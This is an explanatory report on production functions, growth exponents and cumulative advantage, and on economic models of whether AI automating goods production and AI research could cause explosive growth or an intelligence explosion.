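# Production functions, cumulative advantage and the intelligence explosion

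## Production functions, feedback and cumulative advantage

A production function gives the output obtainable from given amounts of inputs, such as labour, machines and ideas. Economists use production functions to explain why economies grow. Since the late 2010s they have also used them to study what happens to growth when artificial intelligence (AI) takes over part of the work, including the work of improving AI. An AI system that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop, because the research's output becomes one of its inputs. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps speeding up without further outside help, a prospect called an "intelligence explosion" since the 1960s. If the loop is weaker, AI still helps, but progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

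### Inputs, outputs and ceilings

A workshop with K machines and L workers might produce Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5 units. With 100 of each, it makes 100 units. From that starting point, doubling only the machines raises output to about 141, since the square root of 2 is about 1.41, while doubling both machines and workers raises it to 200. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function, after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who introduced it in the 1920s.

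The exponents in the formula are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. One percent more machines gives the workshop half a percent more output, however many machines it already has. The sum of the exponents gives the returns to scale, or how output changes when all the inputs grow together. Here the sum is one, so doubling every input doubles output. Growth economists usually multiply the formula by a further term, A, which stands for technology or knowledge. A second workshop can use the same knowledge without taking it away from the first. If A doubles along with the machines and the workers, output quadruples. Ideas matter so much in theories of long-run growth because of these increasing returns.

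Cobb-Douglas has one feature that ought to make a reader suspicious. A single worker with enough machines can make any amount whatever. For many kinds of work this is plainly false (a hundred ovens do not turn one baker into a hundred bakers), and economists then use a more general form, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The two halves are the weights of the inputs. Sigma, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces another: it is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise one percent relative to the price of machines. With sigma at 0.5, rho is −1 and the formula reduces to 2KL/(K + L). Keep labour at 1 and raise the other input to 1, 10 and 100, and output goes to 1, 1.82 and 1.98. It never reaches 2. Other values of sigma give very different results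 from the same inputs:

| Sigma | Output at K = 1 | At K = 10 | At K = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.3 | none |

Any sigma below one implies a ceiling on output, and only more of the scarce input raises it. At sigma 0.5, a second worker raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. But the ceiling may be far away. At sigma 0.9 it is 512, and someone who had only seen K rise from 1 to 10 would struggle to distinguish the process from Cobb-Douglas in noisy data. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If labour had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at sigma 0.5 would be 10. Anyone arguing that some human skill will cap what AI can do therefore needs to know the skill's weight and the value of sigma, not just that sigma is below one.

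In this function, the elasticity of output with respect to K also changes with K. When sigma is 0.5, the elasticity is 0.5 at K = 1, about 0.09 at K = 10 and about 0.01 at K = 100. An estimate from one point on the curve can therefore be badly wrong at another, which is a problem for this subject because the cases of interest lie far outside the data.

### Three regimes of growth

A production function describes output at a single moment. To describe growth, economists separate stocks from flows. A stock is an amount that exists at a given time, like the water in a bath, and a flow is an amount per unit of time, like the water that comes out of the tap each minute. Discoveries per year are a flow that adds to the stock of knowledge.

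In AI, the most important stock is software efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports one simple measure of it. The training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency.

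A physical unit is useful here. In 1953 the economist Joan Robinson complained that economics students learn to write K for capital and become professors before they ask what units it is measured in. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and the choice of unit can change the apparent shape of growth. For example, if a quantity doubles every year, its logarithm grows in a straight line.

The simplest equation for a stock that feeds its own growth is

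dA/dt = kA^p.

The left side is the flow, the growth in A per unit of time; k is a constant; and p, the growth exponent, is the elasticity of the flow with respect to the stock, A. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A grows, this rate falls if p is below one, stays constant if p is one, and rises if p is above one. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

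Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and ten doublings (a factor of 1,024) take about 75 years. With p = 1, every doubling takes a year and ten take ten years, which is ordinary exponential growth. With p = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. Ten doublings then take 3.3 years, and because the times form a shrinking geometric series, infinitely many take 3.4 years. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular growth. No real stock becomes infinite, so the equation must have stopped describing the world by that date.

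Raising p above one changes the kind of growth, but if p is only slightly above one, the change may make little practical difference for a long time. With p = 1.05, the solution still reaches infinity in a finite time, but that time is 29 times as long as the first doubling.

When feedback passes through several steps, the elasticities of those steps multiply. If one percent more software efficiency makes AI systems 0.5 percent more capable, and one percent more capability makes research 0.8 percent faster, this loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to p. Cunningham and colleagues add up these products over all the loops that lead from A back to its own growth, and call the acceleration self-sustaining when the total exceeds one.

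Their condition holds outside inputs fixed, but the 700-fold gain since 2019 came while companies were rapidly hiring researchers and buying chips. Growing outside inputs can cause progress to accelerate, so a chart of AI progress alone cannot show whether feedback contributed. The value of p can also change. As the elasticities in a loop fall, an acceleration can begin, continue for some time and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues think this variation in the elasticities is likely, and add that even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

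### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The British mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the vocabulary for this idea from Good through 28 publications and finds that most of the terms appear only once. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that caught on. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it, and may have coined it, in the 2000s.

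People today disagree about how strong the feedback must be for the term to apply. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use it for any feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert keeps it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. In June 2026, the same month as that article, Clark also distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become productive more quickly and the gains compound.

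These meanings describe different situations. In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement already exists and is not special to AI, since engineers have long designed computer chips on computers. Full autonomy does not guarantee acceleration. An AI system could run every step of its own research with p at 0.5, and each doubling would still take 41 percent longer than the last. Acceleration is also possible without full autonomy, at least for a time, if people remain involved without becoming the scarce input. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish another condition, automatability, which AI research meets when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ human researchers because of regulation or slowness to change.

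"Explosion" also has more than one meaning. In a 2019 paper that Cunningham excerpts, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish a Type I explosion, where growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, where output becomes infinite in finite time. If p is constant and above one, only Type II can happen. Type I needs an exponent that falls towards one as the stock grows, as it does in the equation dA/dt = kA × ln A, where the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Other authors use a threshold growth rate instead. William Nordhaus puts his "Singularity" at economic growth above 20 percent a year, and Tom Davidson's "explosive growth" begins at 30 percent. An economy could grow at a steady rate above either threshold for decades without accelerating.

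METR's researchers gave up on "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. From here on, this report uses it loosely to mean AI contributing to the making of better AI, however strong the feedback loop is and whatever humans still do. The stronger claim is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises with the level of technology while outside inputs such as people and chips stay fixed. An intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research. This definition is broader than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

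### Cumulative advantage

A growth exponent describes one stock. Whether the owner of that stock pulls away from everybody else is a separate matter, and sociologists have thought about it longer than economists of AI have. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, published in 1968, drew on interviews that Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates. The laureates kept remarking that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work, and for discoveries that somebody unknown had made at the same time. Merton named the pattern after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who already have. (He later wrote that Zuckerman should have been a co-author.)

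Credit then brings scientists equipment, students and posts. Merton called this "cumulative advantage", a principle by which "the rich get richer at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". He reported that six American universities had trained 22 percent of the country's doctorates in the physical and biological sciences and 69 percent of the PhDs who went on to win Nobel prizes. These figures fit the principle but don't prove it, since a university that was only good at spotting talent would produce the same pattern.

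Twenty years later, Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* described how initial advantages in training, position and resources lead to further advantages, so that gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". Merton did not expect the gaps to widen for ever, and warned that "the extrapolation of local exponentials is notoriously misleading".

An advantage is cumulative when having it raises the rate at which its holder gains more of it. Many leads are not cumulative in this sense. If one laboratory has finished 110 experiments and another has finished 100, and each finishes ten more a week, the lead stays at ten. If they start level but a better machine lets one of them finish eleven a week, its lead reaches 50 after 50 weeks, but all of that growth comes from the machine rather than from the lead. The lead is cumulative if finished experiments attract grants, so that each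 laboratory completes a tenth of its accumulated total every week. Starting from 110 and 100, the lead then grows from ten to more than 1,100 in 50 weeks, because the leader's larger total lets it finish more experiments each week. The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) makes the same distinction for disadvantages, between incidents whose effects simply sum over time and incidents that make later ones more likely.

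It is also ambiguous whether to measure the lead as a gap or as a ratio. The book chapter *What Is the Matthew Effect?* gives the example of two savers who start with $1,000 and $100 and both earn 10 percent a year. After ten years they have $2,594 and $259. The gap has grown from $900 to $2,335 while the ratio has stayed at ten to one, and the chapter counts this as a relative Matthew effect. Merton's 1968 wording would exclude it because the poorer saver has not become relatively poorer. The mathematical condition in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals* (2020) is that the ratio between two authors' paper counts must not fall over time, so a constant ratio just satisfies it.

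Which of these cases applies depends on the growth exponent, p. Suppose two AI developers follow the same equation, one starting with software efficiency 2 and the other with 1, and the follower's first doubling takes a year. With p = 0.5, they reach 5.0 and 3.3 after two years, so the gap has widened from 1 to 1.7 although the ratio has shrunk from 2 to 1.5. With p = 1, they reach 8 and 4, and with p = 1.5, they reach 68 and 5.8, a ratio of nearly twelve. The gap widens whenever p is above zero, but the ratio widens only when p is above one, which is also the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

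In *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, Bask and Bask (2015) use "cumulative advantage" for the rising path of one individual and "Matthew effect" for the divergence between individuals. They show that two people can both accumulate advantage while the gap between them shrinks. They look for divergence in which the process magnifies small differences and makes it hard for whoever is behind to catch up, a property that Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich had identified in a 2006 review of the field. The distinction also applies to AI, since AI systems might build on their own gains year after year without pulling away from people if people's tools improved as quickly.

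How hard it is to catch up also depends on whether one measures the gap in capability or in time. In all three cases above, the follower reaches each level exactly one year after the leader, because both move along the same curve and neither copies from the other. At p = 1.5, however, that constant one-year lead comes to correspond to a much larger gap in capability.

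## AI as labour that can be built: growth in the production of goods

AI could speed up economic growth without doing any research. Firms with money to invest can build more machines but not more workers. If AI systems, with robot bodies where needed, could do everything workers do, firms could add labour by investing in it, as they do with machines. How much growth follows depends on how completely machines replace people and on what the machines cost.

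### When investment can produce workers

Robert Solow published the standard model of growth through investment in 1956. In his model, an economy makes output from capital K and labour L, saves a fixed share of it, and spends the savings on new machines while some old ones wear out. Suppose output is Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, and technology A and the number of workers L stay fixed. People save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year.

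If capital starts at two and a half years' worth of output, investment adds 8 percent to it in the first year. After subtracting wear, capital grows by 3 percent and output by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 percent. Because capital grows faster than output, each year's savings are smaller relative to the capital that needs replacing. Growth stops when capital is worth four years of output, since all investment then replaces worn-out capital. Output ends up 22 percent higher than it began.

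Now let firms build AI workers that cost c dollars each and are as productive as the average person. Investors get the most output by holding 30 percent of their money in ordinary machines and 70 percent in AI workers, in line with the exponents. Doubling the total doubles K and L together, so output doubles too. (Human workers still count, but less and less as the AI workers multiply.) The production function has become

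Y = B × W,

where W is the value of all the machines and AI workers, and B is the yearly output from each dollar of them. Economists call this an AK model, with A for the constant and K for everything that investment can produce. The letters here differ only because A already stands for technology. With a saving rate s and a share δ of W wearing out each year,

growth rate = s × B − δ.

W does not appear on the right-hand side, so growth no longer slows as the economy gets richer. If B were 0.4, the output per dollar of capital at the start of the Solow example, the economy would grow by 3 percent a year for ever. Cheaper AI workers raise B. Because labour's exponent is 0.7, a tenfold fall in c multiplies B by 10^0.7, or about five.

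Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put American figures into a model of this kind. Starting from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, they put the cost of computer hardware to match it at about $15,000. Their result, rearranged, gives a growth rate before wear of 0.3 × s × (150,000/c)^0.7. With s = 0.2 and c = 15,000, that is 0.3 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.30, or 30 percent a year, which is their threshold for "explosive" growth.

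Modest changes in the assumptions push growth below the threshold. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, a figure at the higher end of the estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth drops to 6 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the cost of a body. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each, and adding one to every $15,000 AI worker would lower growth to about 7 percent. They also treat wear as negligible, though they assume a three-year chip life when pricing hardware. If 30 percent of AI workers and 5 percent of other capital wore out each year, growth in the $15,000 case would be about 10 percent, unless people saved more. However, they estimate that hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years, which would bring even the $150,000 worker below $10,000 within ten years.

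The forum essay *The AI Industrial Explosion* computes a physical counterpart of B: how fast physical capital could reproduce itself once machines did all the work. It uses governments' input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The resulting rate includes the factories and materials that a price for computing power leaves out.

Doubling the human population might double both output and the number of consumers, leaving everyone as rich as before. AI workers don't count as consumers in the model, so the whole gain has to reach existing people as more or better goods. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this is harder without new technology, but they point out that output would rise enormously if everyone in a country lived as its richest residents already do.

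The economist Robin Hanson built an earlier model, first in 1998 and more fully in 2001, in which computers come to do people's jobs. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, machine intelligence is at first so expensive that it does only the tasks where its advantage over people is greatest, but it takes over most jobs as computers get cheaper. Output grows at 4.3 percent a year before the change and at about 40 percent afterwards, roughly the rate at which Hanson assumed that computing capacity improves. The economy's doubling time falls from 16 or 17 years to about two. Nothing in the model makes computers improve any faster, so growth stays steady at the new rate.

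### Increasing returns and the case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu get accelerating growth by adding ideas to the model. They argue that for most of history an economy could accumulate people, because better technology fed a larger population, which had more ideas, and so growth sped up over the centuries. The link broke when families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and AI workers would restore it.

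Erdil and Besiroglu's argument rests on increasing returns from ideas. If technology stays the same, doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output. But a larger economy also spends more on research, which improves technology. They draw on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the estimate that doubling cumulative research effort produces about 0.32 doublings of American productivity. Doubling machines, AI workers and cumulative research effort together therefore multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. Each round of investment more than doubles the output that funds the next, so growth is singular, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite in a finite time.

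This still works if output less than doubles when machines and AI workers do, for example because land is scarce. Their elasticity, summed over everything that investment can expand, only has to exceed 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. (AI that takes over the research itself would add a further loop.)

Erdil and Besiroglu then go through nine objections and judge how likely each is to block explosive growth if AI can broadly replace human labour:

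| Objection | Their main reply | Will it block explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Restrictions would have to hold across the world for decades, against huge incentives | Unlikely |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Land and energy leave room for an economy about 100 times larger | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Delays of 30 to 40 years look like the upper limit, and the last tasks bring the most growth | Unlikely |
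| Unreliable or misaligned AI | It would have to leave many tasks to people, with a low sigma | Unlikely |
| Harder research than expected | AI workers could multiply without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Growth missing from the statistics | Past errors in measuring output were small and not consistently downward | Unlikely |
| A taste for human-made goods | Such tasks are too small a share of the economy | Very unlikely |
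| No acceleration from earlier technologies | None of them let investment produce labour | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits | The economy is thousands of times below them | Very unlikely |

If AI can do most or all economic tasks, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, and they consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. The verdicts are their own judgements and were not calculated from a model, though some of the replies can be checked with arithmetic. For instance, a hundredfold expansion allows about 17 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

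Regulation, unreliable AI and a taste for human-made goods would all affect the economy by leaving some tasks to people. Slow automation would do the same for a time. The force of nearly half the items on the list therefore depends on how much a few remaining human tasks can limit growth.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones took up this problem in 2017, in the paper that Cunningham and colleagues regard as the foundation of the economics of recursive self-improvement. In their model, output combines the results of many tasks. Machines can fully replace people in the automated tasks, only people can do the rest, and the automated share rises over time. Sigma between tasks is below one, so plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. The model reduces to AK if machines can do every task in the production of goods, but labour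 can still limit output if even one essential task stays human.

Economists call the drag from slow tasks the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied the performing arts in the 1960s. A string quartet still needs four players, but their wages rise with productivity elsewhere in the economy. As machines make some tasks cheap, those tasks take up a smaller share of spending and the slow ones a larger share. The growth rate of the whole economy then moves towards that of the slow tasks.

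Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), report that the share of American business income going to computers and related equipment rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Meanwhile, chips came to hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If sigma were above one, the accompanying fall in the price of computing should have raised computing's share of income.

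It is possible to calculate how much an economy gains when some of its tasks become free. The case of sigma = 0.5 works like a journey. If a third of the travelling time goes on a train and the train becomes instantaneous, the other two thirds remain, and average speed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. More generally, if the newly free tasks account for a share x of spending, Jones and Tonetti's formula is

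gain in output = (1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Tasks that become free | Sigma 0.3 | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | × 1.009 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour (one third) | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use sigma = 0.3, so unlimited free software would make the United States less than one percent richer. Unlimited free cognitive labour would raise output by 19 percent. (The blog Conversable Economist, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), attaches the 19 percent to half of all economic inputs, but at this sigma the formula gives 35 percent for a half.)

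These gains look small partly because the formula assumes that people whose tasks have become free do not move to the tasks that are still scarce. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, they do move, and they are equally good at the new work. The exponent then becomes 1/(1 − σ), and free cognitive labour raises output by 78 percent instead of 19. With a tenth of tasks still scarce and σ at 0.5, output rises 100-fold instead of tenfold. Neither assumption can be exactly right. Some accountants could become electricians, but it would take time, and not all of them would be good at it.

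When people can move between tasks, most of the gain also comes late. At sigma 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks multiplies output by four. Going from half to 90 percent multiplies it by another 25, and from 90 to 99 percent by another 100. An economy could therefore automate at a constant pace for decades with little acceleration, then grow extremely fast as it automated the last human tasks.

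Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), takes history as evidence that weak links, his term for tasks that hold back the rest, strongly limit output. Americans now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has risen far less, because people still have to choose which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, engines and the internet arrived. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but only after the vast majority of the weak links are gone.

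### Putting dates on it

To measure how fast automation has progressed, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate the share done by machines in each decade. For American private business, the share rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Combining this with official productivity data, they infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would have been lost.

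The results therefore depend heavily on a chatbot's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half the measured rate, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

They then simulate the future with sigma at 0.3. Their simulations automate research as well as the production of goods, which creates a feedback loop that automating production alone would not. Even so, if machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. People in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been at constant growth.

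Growth rises much faster if machines in every industry improve as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In this simulation, growth nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. But growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the American average, so the simulation shows what would happen in a different economy more than it forecasts this one.

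Jones and Tonetti run each simulation under three assumptions about the share of tasks left to humans: it eventually reaches zero, it stays at 3 percent forever, or it shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If 3 percent remain, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. But with the private-business numbers, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. So if automation is slow, growth this century hardly depends on whether machines will ever do the last few tasks.

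### What separates the two camps

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to weak links. The camps do disagree about sigma, with Erdil and Besiroglu relying on estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 and Jones and Tonetti choosing 0.3. But the higher estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy, which firms can do partly by automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore argue that these estimates are an upper limit on the sigma between tasks. That is a good reason to prefer a low value, but it doesn't make 0.3 reliable for an economy where most tasks are almost free, since nobody has observed one.

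The two sides use similar figures for the share of tasks that will stay human. Erdil and Besiroglu think that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10 percent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 5 percent to illustrate permanent weak links, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. With 5 percent of tasks left to humans and people free to move between tasks, output eventually rises about 22,000-fold at sigma 0.7 and 72-fold at sigma 0.3.

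Even the smaller of these gains would be explosive if it came quickly. A 72-fold increase over 16 years is growth of 30 percent a year, while over a century it is 4.4 percent a year. Both gains depend on a practically unlimited supply of machines for the automated tasks, which would take time to achieve. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time of their paper could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

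The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as sigma. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because of earlier automation than in the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper discussed there, whose fastest scenario reaches 13 percent. Since 1950, machines in private business have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. To cut the human share of tasks from 19 percent in 2023 to 1 percent in 2040, they would have to take over about 17 percent of the remainder each year, ten times the historical rate. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023, too early to show whether AI has begun to raise that rate.

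## When automated research speeds itself up

Economists also treat research as production. Its inputs are researchers and existing knowledge, and its output is new knowledge. In most fields, new knowledge does not create more researchers, at least not quickly. AI research could be an exception. If AI systems did the research and found ways to run AI on fewer chips, the same chips could run more AI researchers the next month. But discoveries tend to get harder as a field matures, and progress speeds up only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for that.

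### The idea production function

Charles Jones published the standard equation for research in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the stock of knowledge, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is. Jones used A for the technology of a whole economy. Economists have since applied the equation to single technologies, and for AI, A is software efficiency.

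Lambda measures how little parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. If two laboratories each spend a month discovering the same training trick, one laboratory's work is redundant. Doubling the number of researchers doubles monthly progress when lambda is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 when lambda is 0.5.

Beta measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. The first people to speed up a chess program can delete obviously wasteful steps, while later programmers have to look for gains of a fraction of a percent. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If beta is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

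If the number of researchers stays fixed, L^λ is constant, so the growth exponent p is 1 − β and the growth rate falls whenever β is above zero. Yet technology has grown fairly steadily. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Jones attributed this to population growth that technology itself had made possible.

For A to grow at a constant rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. This means that

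growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. If r is 0.5, a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year supports 2 percent annual growth in technology. If λ is 1 and the starting stock of technology is negligible, r is also the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research doubles. In that case, the solution of Jones's equation is A^β = βδ × (cumulative research), so doubling cumulative research multiplies A by 2^(1/β), or 2^r.

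### Ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. It found that effort was rising substantially while progress per researcher was falling sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A follow-up from the same year, cited on the blog Nintil, extends the finding beyond the United States.

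The pattern also appears in figures for the whole American economy, which *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) takes from the same work. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research inputs by 5.15 percent. The country doubled its research effort about every 13 years to keep productivity growing at this modest pace. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues use a slightly different method, which gives a beta of 3.1 if lambda is 1. This makes r 0.32, the value Erdil and Besiroglu used in their model of explosive growth.

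However, ideas can get harder to find even when r is well above one. Chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s. The number of researchers needed rose 18-fold, which is about four doublings, so r for chips comes out near 5.

### Replacing the researchers

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

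dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

The growth exponent has risen from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. It exceeds one when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the condition with a numerical example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than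 twice as much work as the one before.

If lambda is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the equation gives exact times for any r. When r is 1.2, beta is 0.83, p is 1.17 and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. When r is 0.7, beta is 1.43, p is 0.57 and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
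|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months | 53 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

At r = 1.2, growth is singular, and the model reaches infinity after 9.2 months. At r = 0.7, as at any r below one, progress slows from the start, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient in under ten months. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to a year of progress in leading AI systems when they wrote, which also drew on better chips and more spending.

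Lambda also matters separately from r. If r is 1.2, lowering lambda from 1 to 0.5 about doubles the time the model takes to reach infinity, to 17.8 months. Duplicated work brings growth closer to plain exponential, whether r is above or below one. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than people do, because developers can copy them and let them share databases.

The one-month starting point comes from a separate effect of automation. Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that a developer with enough chips to train such a system in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. They guess that this sudden increase in the workforce would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. They use one month to allow also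 for gains in capability. The jump would happen at any value of r, but r would determine whether progress sped up or slowed down afterwards.

### Measuring the return to research

Nobody has data on AI systems doing all of AI research, so estimates of r come from data on research by people. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input, as above. It works well if both have grown exponentially for a long time. Erdil and colleagues compare it with three alternatives. The first approximates Jones's equation by a straight-line regression. The second adds random noise to the equation and finds the values of lambda and beta that make the observed history most likely. The third, which can be used when data are scarce, starts with a wide range of plausible values and narrows it with the available data.

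All four methods work poorly when inputs and outputs grow together. If both grow exponentially, we can estimate only the ratio of lambda to beta from the data, so a lambda of 1 and a beta of 2 fit exactly as well as a lambda of 0.5 and a beta of 1. For the American economy, the correlation between research inputs and productivity is 0.974, so 67 years of data provide about as much information on the separate values as three independent observations.

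Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem in those data. Their best estimate of r was about 0.25, close to that of Bloom and colleagues, but they could not rule out a lambda of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect on progress. They conclude that anyone who trusts the estimate must already believe, for other reasons, that researchers drive productivity. They also cite criticism that the results of Bloom and colleagues, especially for chips, change when research effort is measured in other reasonable ways.

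Computer chess provides better data. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency from 2013 to 2024, and they used the daily count of completed tests over that period as the research input. They estimated lambda at 0.39, beta at 0.48 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on r, so the true value of r could be above or below one. With lambda at 0.39, a hundredfold increase in the research input would speed up progress only about sixfold.

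Chess also shows how inaccurate the simple method can be. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing these rates gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, and implies that progress would accelerate rapidly when the fitted value implies that it would slow.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had just one figure each for the growth of efficiency. They combined it with a count of the people who had published papers on the subject:

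| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

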